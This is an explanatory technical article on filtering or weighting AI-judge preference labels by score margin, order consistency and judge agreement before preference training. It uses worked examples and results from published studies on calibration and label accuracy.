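# Filtering AI-judge preference labels by margin before training a stronger model

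## What are AI-judge preference labels, and why discard some of them?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on many thousands of these labels so that it writes the sort of answer people prefer. The labels can come from human annotators or from an AI judge, which may be a language model asked which answer is better or a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score. Some of the judge's verdicts are close. Filtering means dropping those pairs, or giving them less weight, when training another model.

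### One prompt, from two answers to a trained policy

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, reproduce a prompt from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One answer suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The other asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. A small AI judge prefers the list, so the list becomes the "chosen" answer and the counter-question the "rejected" one. Prompt, answers and verdict together make a preference pair. (The human annotator had preferred the counter-question, which will matter below.)

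A reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. A language model compares both answers in one prompt. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, numbered the answers, prompted Google's PaLM 2 to pick the better one, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word. Probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 are a soft label. Rounding them to a win for the first answer gives a hard label.

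The Bradley–Terry model connects scores with preferences. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the bracket is the score margin. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. With scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the margin is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52, barely above chance. Both cases get the same hard label because it records only which answer is preferred.

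Developers can then use the labels to train the policy, the model that writes answers, in either of two ways. The older way starts by fitting a reward model so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the recorded preferences. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its initial version.

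Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the policy that is optimal under that penalised objective. Its probabilities reveal the reward of every answer, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the policy can learn from the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

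$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and $\Delta(y)$ is how far training has moved the log-probability of answer $y$. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists moving away from the reference. The whole expression inside $\sigma$, $\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, is the implicit margin.

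At the start of training, the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities, so the implicit margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The implicit margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. The gradient weights each pair by how far the policy is from agreeing with its label, so this pair has a weight of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 in the next update.

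Reversing the label without changing the policy makes the implicit margin −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62. So when the policy already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label gets more weight than the right one would. The formula also leaves out the judge's margin, so a verdict at 0.52 counts as much as one at 0.99. Filtering or weighting labels by the judge's margin is an attempt to restore that information.

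### Why use a weaker judge?

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. In their main experiments, the judge was larger than the policy. Tao and Li instead trained a judge of only 125 million parameters on some human-labelled pairs, had it label the rest, and used those labels to train policies of up to 13 billion parameters. These policies scored about as well as policies trained on human labels, or better. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, also use judges smaller than the policy, with about half a billion parameters or fewer. They argue that pairs of answers are easy to generate but expensive to label, and that a small judge, once trained, can label new pairs very cheaply.

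The other reason concerns future models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, examines how people could supervise a model whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. It trained large models on labels from a much smaller one, which stood in for the human supervisor. The small model corresponds to a weak judge and the large ones to strong students. The study measured the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as the same student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the correctly trained student 80%, the share is 0.25. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. In reward modelling, the task closest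 to preference labelling, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

Training rewards agreement with the label even when the label is wrong. Scattered mistakes partly cancel over many examples, but a student model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose, then began to drop well before the end of its first pass through the data. But in the same experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did.

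The problem remains open. In the worst case, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher. In the underlying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference pairs, including training on only the teacher's confident labels. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The best of the four methods recovered 0.23 of the gap. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 in five days, but one of their best methods brought no clear gain on a production model, because the untrained strong model's preference margins were too weak to use for correcting labels.

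### Two signs of doubt

A small score margin is the obvious sign that a judge is unsure. The other sign, which applies only when a language model reads both answers together, is that its preferred answer changes when their order is swapped. This can happen because such judges have a position bias, which means they favour an answer partly for where it appears in the prompt. For example, a judge may prefer the vegetable list when it comes first and the other answer when that comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) calls this a position flip. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders shows order consistency. Order does not affect a reward model that scores each answer alone.

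Lee and colleagues found that position bias is especially common in smaller judges, which is a problem for anyone using them to save money. To reduce the bias, they had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the average is 0.55, so the reversed verdict becomes a near tie. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, so small margins and reversed verdicts tend to occur together. They are still distinct, because a judge can be confident in both orders and contradict itself.

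A pair that shows either sign is ambiguous. A hard filter drops every pair below some threshold, while a confidence weight keeps the pair but multiplies its loss by a number between 0 and 1.

### Should the doubtful pairs go?

The case for removing flipped pairs is that their labels are often wrong. Shaik and colleagues ran four small open judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that comes with reference verdicts. The judges' first verdict was right 60 to 69% of the time on pairs where it stayed the same after the responses were swapped, and 47 to 51% of the time on flipped pairs. A figure near 50% is almost guaranteed for flipped pairs, because exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer, so accuracy averaged over both orders is 50% however good the judge. A hard label from a flipped pair is therefore no more reliable than a coin toss. Keeping only the consistent pairs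 would still have left a dataset in which roughly a third of the labels were wrong.

Tao and Li scored answers with an independent reward model. Where their weak judge agreed with the human annotators, the chosen answer beat the rejected one by 2.27 points on average. Where it disagreed, the chosen answer trailed by 0.36. This suggests that the judge disagreed with the annotators mostly when the answers were similar in quality. These disagreements were not necessarily the judge's errors, because in 44% of them the reward model scored the judge's choice higher. The vegetable question is one of these, with 6.82 for the list and 3.25 for the counter-question. And if two answers are about equally good, a wrong label between them does limited harm.

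The case against filtering is statistical. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the information that one comparison adds to an estimate of the reward grows with how much the answers differ in their features and is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins. That factor is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. In one of their example pairs, which asks who the president of South Africa is, one answer names Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. A capable student probably gains little from learning which to prefer. Tao and Li give a much closer pair, two replies about wearing a life jacket while snorkelling, over which GPT-4 split five to five in ten trials. A student that already writes competent answers mostly has close choices like this left to learn, and a filter that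 keeps only large margins would remove them.

However, the formula assumes that each label is a noisy reading of the preferences the model is supposed to learn. A weak judge's small margin can mean that the answers are nearly equal, or that the judge cannot see a difference that would be obvious to a better judge. The value of small-margin labels therefore depends largely on how often they are correct. If they are right 55% of the time, a large number of them still carries a usable signal. If they are right 50% of the time, they are noise, and below 50% they push the model toward the worse answers.

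### Accurate labels, accurate reward models, good policies

Studies of filtering measure success at three points, and a gain at one may not carry over to the next. Label accuracy is the share of the judge's labels that match a reference, usually a human label. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which a reward model trained on those labels scores the better answer higher. Policy quality is how good the final model's answers are. Lee and colleagues had people compare the answers. Afzali and colleagues use gold reward accuracy, which is how often an independent reward model scores the trained model's answer above that of its starting checkpoint. Other work reports a length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won against a reference model after correcting for answer length. An independent reward model is itself an AI judge, so a filter can look better than it is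 if that model and the labeling judge have similar biases.

Tao and Li show that label accuracy and policy quality can be only loosely related. Their judge matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time, yet training on all its labels raised the student's average score from the independent reward model by 2.61 points. Training only on the pairs where the judge and humans agreed, a cleaner selection than any real filter could make, raised it by 2.56 points, though the smaller dataset may have offset some of the benefit. Training only on the pairs where they disagreed still raised it by 1.79 points. These gains are measured against the student before any fine-tuning, so part of each may come from the preliminary step, in which the student learns to imitate the chosen answers.

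Reward-model accuracy is no more reliable a guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the policies' improvement. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their theory suggests that an error about an answer the policy almost never writes hardly affects training, and that an undeservedly low score for a mediocre answer can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it.

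Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on how long the policy trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained against two four-billion-parameter judges, only one of which was specially trained to judge. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the specially trained judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the other policy's 542. The specially trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout when the judges answered without reasoning.

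## How is a judge's doubt measured and turned into a filter or a weight?

Filtering requires a number for each pair that reflects how sure the judge was. Developers can get this number from a reward model's scores, or from a language model's ratings or verdict probabilities. They can also compare several judges, or look at how strongly the policy itself separates the two answers.

### Scores and ratings

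With a reward model, the number is the score margin:

$$m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

If the judge labelled the pair itself, $m$ cannot be negative, because the chosen answer is the one with the higher score. If people labelled it, a negative $m$ means that the reward model gave a higher score to the answer they rejected. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value of $m$, which measures the strength of the model's preference but not its direction.

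A language model can instead grade each answer against a rubric. If $s(x,y)$ is the grade, the rating gap is $s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded six answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 6. Grading all six in one query takes fewer queries, but the order of the answers can again affect the grades. One of the six was GPT-4o's own answer, which always came last, so any bias for or against the last position always affected that answer's grade.

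Whole-number grades also produce many ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade answers from 1 to 9. Going by the most probable grade, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. The alternative is the expected grade, which weights each possible grade $k$ by the probability the judge gives it:

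$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,P(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives the other a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The most probable grade is 7 for both, but the expected grades are 7.4 and 7.1. When the most probable grades tied, comparing expected grades gave the right preference about 70% of the time. So the judge's probabilities often contain a preference that tied whole-number grades don't show.

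### Verdict probabilities

When a language model compares two answers directly, it assigns a raw score, or logit, to each possible verdict. The logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ give the verdict probability:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

The closer the judge's preference probability is to 0.5, the greater its doubt. The difference $z_A - z_B$ is analogous to a reward model's score margin.

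Asking the judge to reason in writing first can destroy this signal. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, it averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. After writing out its reasons, GPT-4o put nearly all the probability on one verdict, so close calls and clear wins looked alike. The effect was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard deviation fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

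If a commercial model does not reveal its probabilities, developers can run the same comparison several times and count. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the disagreement among $N$ runs as

$$1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where the three counts are the verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. Seven verdicts for A, two for B and one tie give 0.3. This is an expensive way to learn little about most pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 80 prompts with two judges. One judge was unanimous on 92.5% of the prompts and the other on 76 to 82%, so the count could not rank most pairs by doubt at all.

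Repeating the same query also fails to reveal position bias. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the two images changed places, but only 10.5% when it saw the same query again.

### Several judges, or the policy itself

Another approach is to ask several reward models and see whether they agree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten on the same human-labelled pairs in different random orders. For each pair they computed the mean margin and its standard deviation:

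$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m_j, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(m_j-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of reward models and $m_j$ is the margin from model $j$. In one example pair, the user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of programme the user wants. The mean margin is 0.0027 and the spread is 0.22. In another pair, one answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other gives it. The mean margin is 9.16 and the spread is 0.99.

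The spread is therefore larger for the obvious pair than for the near tie. The spread generally grew toward both ends of the range of margins, so a filter that dropped the pairs with the largest spread would discard some of the clearest ones. Dividing the mean by the spread avoids this, giving a ratio of about 0.01 for the running question and 9 for the address. Converting scores to probabilities first, as in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), also helps, because margins of 8 and 10 both give probabilities above 0.999. In that study, the spread across five small reward models averaged 0.039 on the probability scale.

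The implicit margin, $\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$, needs no reward model, but it requires a model with some preference training, because the margin is zero for every pair before training. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compared its answer probabilities before and after. They left out $\beta$, which scales the margins without changing their order. A one-billion-parameter model gave similar margins, so a small model is enough.

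But those implicit margins correlated only weakly with the margins from a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy's implicit margin favoured the correct one by 5.5. It is also unclear whether to keep pairs with large or small implicit margins, because a large margin may mean that the preference is clear or only that the model has already learned it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the 10 to 15% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, because they produce the largest DPO gradients. A later section describes methods that combine implicit margins with score margins.

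For labelling, it seems better to train a small model as a reward model than to use imitation training and DPO. Afzali and colleagues tried both with the same small models. As reward models, they agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time on average. After imitation training and DPO, with labels taken from their answer probabilities, they agreed 54.9% of the time, and training took twice as long.

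### Costs and scales

The table gives the number of model runs it takes to compare six answers to one prompt in all 15 pairings.

| Measure | Runs for six answers | Extra training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 6 | One reward model | Unbounded |
| Rating gap | 1 if graded together, 6 if separately | None | Set by the rubric |
| Verdict probability | 15, or 30 in both orders | None | 0 to 1 |
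| Spread across ten reward models | 60 | Ten reward models | Zero upward |
| Implicit margin | 12 | A short DPO run | Unbounded, proportional to $\beta$ |

These runs differ greatly in price. Sixty runs of a 125-million-parameter model may well cost less than one query to a large commercial model. Verdict probabilities are the only measure whose cost grows with the number of pairs rather than the number of answers, but the difference is small for most preference datasets because they have just two answers per prompt.

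The scales are harder to reconcile. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its preferences, so a single score means nothing on its own. Adding a constant doesn't change the margin between two scores either, but multiplying the scores does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model in which the noise in judgments has an adjustable scale $s$. In that model, a margin $m$ gives a preference probability of $\sigma(m/s)$, which matches the familiar Bradley–Terry formula only when $s$ is 1. A margin of 0.8 then gives a probability of 0.69 if $s$ is 1 and 0.60 if $s$ is 2.

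Training can leave a reward model's margins on the wrong scale. If the model orders all its training pairs correctly, it can always lower its loss further by stretching every margin, which is why Deng and colleagues call for regularisation or early stopping. A reward model that trains for too long can look more confident without being more accurate. A calibration check can detect this. Of the pairs to which the model gives a probability of 0.69, about 69% should have the right label.

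Rating gaps have a different problem, because nothing ensures that the step from 2 to 4 represents the same improvement as the step from 4 to 6. Implicit margins depend on $\beta$, so halving it halves them all. They also add up log-probabilities word by word, so long answers tend to produce large values. Deng and colleagues put different margins on a common scale by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest:

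$$\frac{\min(\max(m,L),U)-L}{U-L}$$

The limits $L$ and $U$ are tuning choices. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but a value of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such labels are right.

### Thresholds, rankings and weights

The simplest hard filter uses a fixed threshold $\tau$ and keeps a pair only if $m > \tau$.

Under a top-N rule, the developer scores every pair in the dataset before filtering, then keeps the N per cent with the largest margins. This is still a threshold, but its value depends on the data, because it equals the smallest margin among the pairs kept.

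For the confidence weight, Afzali and colleagues use

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

$C$ is 0 for a tie and nearly 1 for a very large margin, because $\sigma(m)$ runs from 0.5 to nearly 1. If $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the label is right, $C$ is that probability minus the probability that the label is wrong.

For example, three pairs might have margins of 0.1, 0.8 and 3, with a threshold of 0.5. Every pair has the same loss, 0.69, at the start of DPO training, so only the filtering or weighting rule determines how much each pair contributes.

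| Margin $m$ | Probability $\sigma(m)$ | Threshold of 0.5 | Share of loss after filtering | Weight $C$ | Share of loss under weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | Drop | 0% | 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | Keep | 50% | 0.38 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.953 | Keep | 50% | 0.91 | 68% |

Filtering and weighting treat the near tie almost identically. They differ more on the middle pair, which counts as much as the clear pair after filtering but less than half as much under weighting. Weighting also avoids a sudden jump at the threshold. Pairs with margins of 0.49 and 0.51 get weights of 0.24 and 0.25, whereas the filter drops the first and keeps the second in full.

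These shares change during training because DPO gives less weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly. Suppose the implicit margin of the clear pair has risen to 2 while that of the middle pair is still 0. DPO's own factor is then 0.12 for the clear pair and 0.5 for the middle one. Multiplying by $C$ gives 0.11 and 0.19, so the middle pair now has the larger weight.

Afzali and colleagues chose this formula over the raw margin because the margin has no upper limit and could make training unstable. They also tried three alternatives, which all did worse on average. One was $\sigma(m)$ itself, which gives a tie half the maximum weight. The other two were $\min(m, 1)$, which gives all margins above 1 the same weight, and $\min(0.2m, 1)$, which reaches full weight only at a margin of 5. They describe $C$ as well calibrated, but the formula guarantees only that it stays between 0 and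 1, so if the reward model is overconfident, the weights will be too high.

None of these rules measures whether the chosen answer is good, and a large margin can separate a terrible answer from a bad one. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two thresholds to select pairs for safety training. The answers' risk scores must differ by more than $\tau_{\text{margin}}$, and the chosen answer's risk must be below $\tau_{\text{winner}}$. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, a pair with risks of 0.9 and 0.6 has a large enough margin but is rejected because the chosen answer's risk is too high.

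*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses a similar rule for ratings. The chosen answer must score at least 5 out of 6, and the rejected one at least two points lower. The required gap shrinks to one point when the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. This correction is reasonable if those high ratings are due to bias, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are.

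### When the verdict depends on the order

An order-consistency filter keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same answer in both presentation orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* also describes a lenient version, which keeps a pair if the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other.

Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. A wins the first comparison, and B wins the second with 0.65. The verdicts conflict, so the filter drops the pair. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives A (0.80 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.575, which keeps the pair with A as the chosen answer. Substituting 0.575 for $\sigma(m)$ in the formula for $C$ gives the pair a weight of 0.15.

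Suppose the judge gives A 0.55 and 0.53 on another pair. The verdicts agree, so the filter keeps the pair, even though its average of 0.54 is closer to a tie than the average of the pair the filter dropped.

This happens because the filter compares the judge's preference with its position bias. On the logit scale, 0.80 (A shown first) is 1.39 and 0.35 (A shown second) is −0.62. Half their sum, 0.38, is the judge's preference for A, and half their difference, 1.00, is the advantage of coming first. The verdict flips when the position effect is larger than the preference. In the other pair, the preference is only 0.16, but the position effect is 0.04, so the verdict holds. The same filter is much stricter with a judge that has a strong position bias, and will discard pairs on which that judge has a real preference.

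Whether it is worth averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi let Llama-3.1-8B pick either answer or declare a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. Their scoring gives a tie half a point, so much of the gain came from resolving conflicts that would otherwise have counted as ties. The more recent *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 18 judges and found that only Gemini 3 Flash, which often reversed its verdict while confident, gained significantly from averaging.

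Checking both orders doubles the number of judgments, but a small margin in one order is a poor predictor of whether the verdict will flip when the order is swapped. In tests by Shaik and colleagues, a predictor based on the verdict margin could tell a flipped pair from a stable one 52 to 74% of the time, depending on the judge, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor based on the judge's internal activations was right 62 to 85% of the time, though they did not test whether it would save computation in practice.

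### When the scale or the dataset changes

Suppose a developer retrains the reward model and all its margins halve. The three pairs in the first example now have margins of 0.05, 0.4 and 1.5. The threshold of 0.5 now keeps one of them instead of two, although the judge's ranking has not changed. A top-N rule keeps the same pairs as before. The confidence weights fall to 0.02, 0.20 and 0.64, which gives the clear pair a larger share of the total weight. So confidence weighting also depends on the judge's scale, but its effect changes less abruptly than that of a fixed threshold.

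Moving to a new dataset can change how much data a fixed threshold keeps, or how strict a top-percentage rule is. Suppose 60% of pairs in one dataset have margins above 0.5, but only 10% do in another. A fixed threshold of 0.5 keeps just those pairs, which applies the same standard to both datasets but may leave too little data. A top-30% rule keeps 30% of each dataset. It discards half of the first dataset's pairs above 0.5, and two thirds of the pairs it keeps from the second fall below 0.5. Deng and colleagues add a minimum standard to their top-N rule by excluding every pair with a negative margin.

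With whole-number ratings, a threshold can also be too coarse to control how much data is kept. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required gap from one point to two cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 55,402, so a developer who wanted half the data could not get it from the threshold alone. At five points, only 1,815 pairs remained.

Percentages do not transfer reliably either. Afzali and colleagues found that the best value of N varied across datasets. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with a related setting, the target gap between the policy's probabilities for the two answers. They choose this target from the distribution of gaps before training, but recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for datasets with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for datasets with large ones.

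An order-consistency filter has no threshold to set, but the share of pairs it removes depends on the data. Shaik and colleagues found that the judge Qwen3-8B reversed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench and 17% on MT-Bench, a set of answers to 80 questions, when the order of the answers was swapped.

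## Are low-margin labels wrong more often?

Dropping near ties makes the remaining labels more accurate only if the judge makes more mistakes when its margin is small. Reward models mostly fit this pattern, although they are sometimes wrong by large margins. The evidence is mixed for language models that give a verdict with a probability. In one test, the average probability was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts.

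### What a calibrated margin predicts

Here, a label is right if it matches the choice of a random person from the population whose preferences the reward model learned. If 52% of people prefer one answer, even a perfect judge can match only 52% of them. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are right. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the margins are correctly scaled, a label with margin $m$ is right with probability $\sigma(m)$.

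Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge labels 1,000 pairs, 200 at each of five margins.

| Margin $m$ | Chance the label is right | Wrong labels out of 200 | Accuracy if the filter keeps only this margin and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 95 | 74.2% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 76 | 79.7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 54 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 24 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9 | 95.3% |

Dropping the two lowest groups raises accuracy from 74.2% to 85.5%. It also throws away 400 labels, of which about 230 were right.

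A hard filter can work even if the judge is not fully calibrated. It ranks pairs by margin and drops those below a cut-off, so accuracy only has to rise with the margin. Weighting pairs by confidence also requires the judge's probabilities to be accurate.

### How closely reward models follow the curve

The early evidence was encouraging. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy roughly followed the logistic curve in preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters, according to *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). That range includes models as small as Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge, while newer tests mostly use larger ones.

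Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy for implicit margins. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model some DPO training, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and used a separate reward model's rankings as the correct ones. They then took the pairs with the smallest and largest implicit margins for each prompt. The model ordered 55% of the smallest-margin pairs correctly and 63% of the largest-margin pairs. Accuracy rose with the margin, but the model still misordered more than a third of the largest-margin pairs.

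Score margins did better in *WildReward*, where Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to answers in real conversations. On RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose steadily as they excluded pairs with smaller margins. The expected calibration error was only 2.76%. To compute it, they sorted predictions into bins by probability and averaged the gap between mean probability and actual accuracy in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight.

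However, that figure comes after a correction. Peng and colleagues converted margins to probabilities with $\sigma(am+b)$, fitting $a$ and $b$ on half of the benchmark and measuring the error on the other half. Their reward model's scores run from 1 to 4, so no margin can exceed 3 and the uncorrected $\sigma(m)$ cannot exceed about 0.95. The result shows that the margins contain good information about accuracy, but a developer would need some correctly labelled pairs to turn them into probabilities. Those pairs should also resemble the data to be filtered, because the correction was tested only on the same benchmark it was fitted to.

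How a model learns to judge makes a large difference to its calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results on RewardBench, another test of reward models. A 32-billion-parameter language model used as a baseline had a calibration error of 26.72%, while reward models trained to predict a distribution of scores had errors of 10.62% and 5.18%.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the one correct answer out of four. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, and strongest for safety and for staying on topic. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence predicts correctness less well in mathematics because a small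 slip can make a whole answer wrong. If so, a single threshold for a mixed dataset would leave more errors among the mathematics pairs than among the others. Calibration on pairs could differ, though, because the study measured choices among four answers.

### An audit of kept and discarded labels

Few studies have people check the labels that a filter discards. Ryu, Jo and colleagues did so in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (September 2026), while building a reward model for grammatical error correction. Three language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) compared pairs of corrected sentences, and the filter kept a pair only if all three preferred the same correction. This filter uses agreement between judges rather than a score margin, but a 2–1 split, like a small margin, is a sign of doubt.

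Four annotators then judged 50 pairs that the filter had kept and 50 that it had discarded. For each pair, they chose one of the two corrections or called the comparison difficult. Ryu and colleagues counted a consensus when at least three annotators made the same choice.

| Annotators' judgment | Kept pairs (3–0) | Discarded pairs (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus for the judges' label | 24 | 11 |
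| Consensus against the judges' label | 7 | 8 |
| No consensus | 19 | 31 |

Among pairs where people reached a consensus, the label matched it in 77.4% of the kept pairs (24 of 31) and 57.9% of the discarded ones (11 of 19). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 60 to 89% for the kept labels and 36 to 77% for the discarded ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

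There is stronger evidence that the filter found pairs with a clearer answer. People reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones (p = 0.027). But they contradicted almost the same number of labels in both groups, seven and eight. In this sample, the filter mostly removed pairs on which people couldn't agree either, and it is hard to call a label wrong without an agreed answer.

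If the true accuracy of the discarded labels is near 58%, they still contain some signal. The confidence weight from the previous section (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong) would be 0.16 for a discarded label and 0.55 for a kept one. Dropping a pair sets its weight to zero, which may be reasonable if labels are plentiful but wasteful if they are scarce. However, random guessing would get at least 11 out of 19 right about a third of the time, so the audit cannot rule out that the discarded labels were no better than chance.

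A separate comparison with existing human judgments, on the SEEDA benchmark, also found a modest benefit. The majority verdict of the three judges matched the human judgments on 79.0% of pairs. When all three judges agreed, they matched on 83.1%, only slightly better than the best single judge's 80.5% on all pairs.

### Disagreement in published datasets

Many developers start from a public preference dataset. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) checked five of these datasets with an independent 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It disagreed with fewer labels in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature makes one answer plainly worse.

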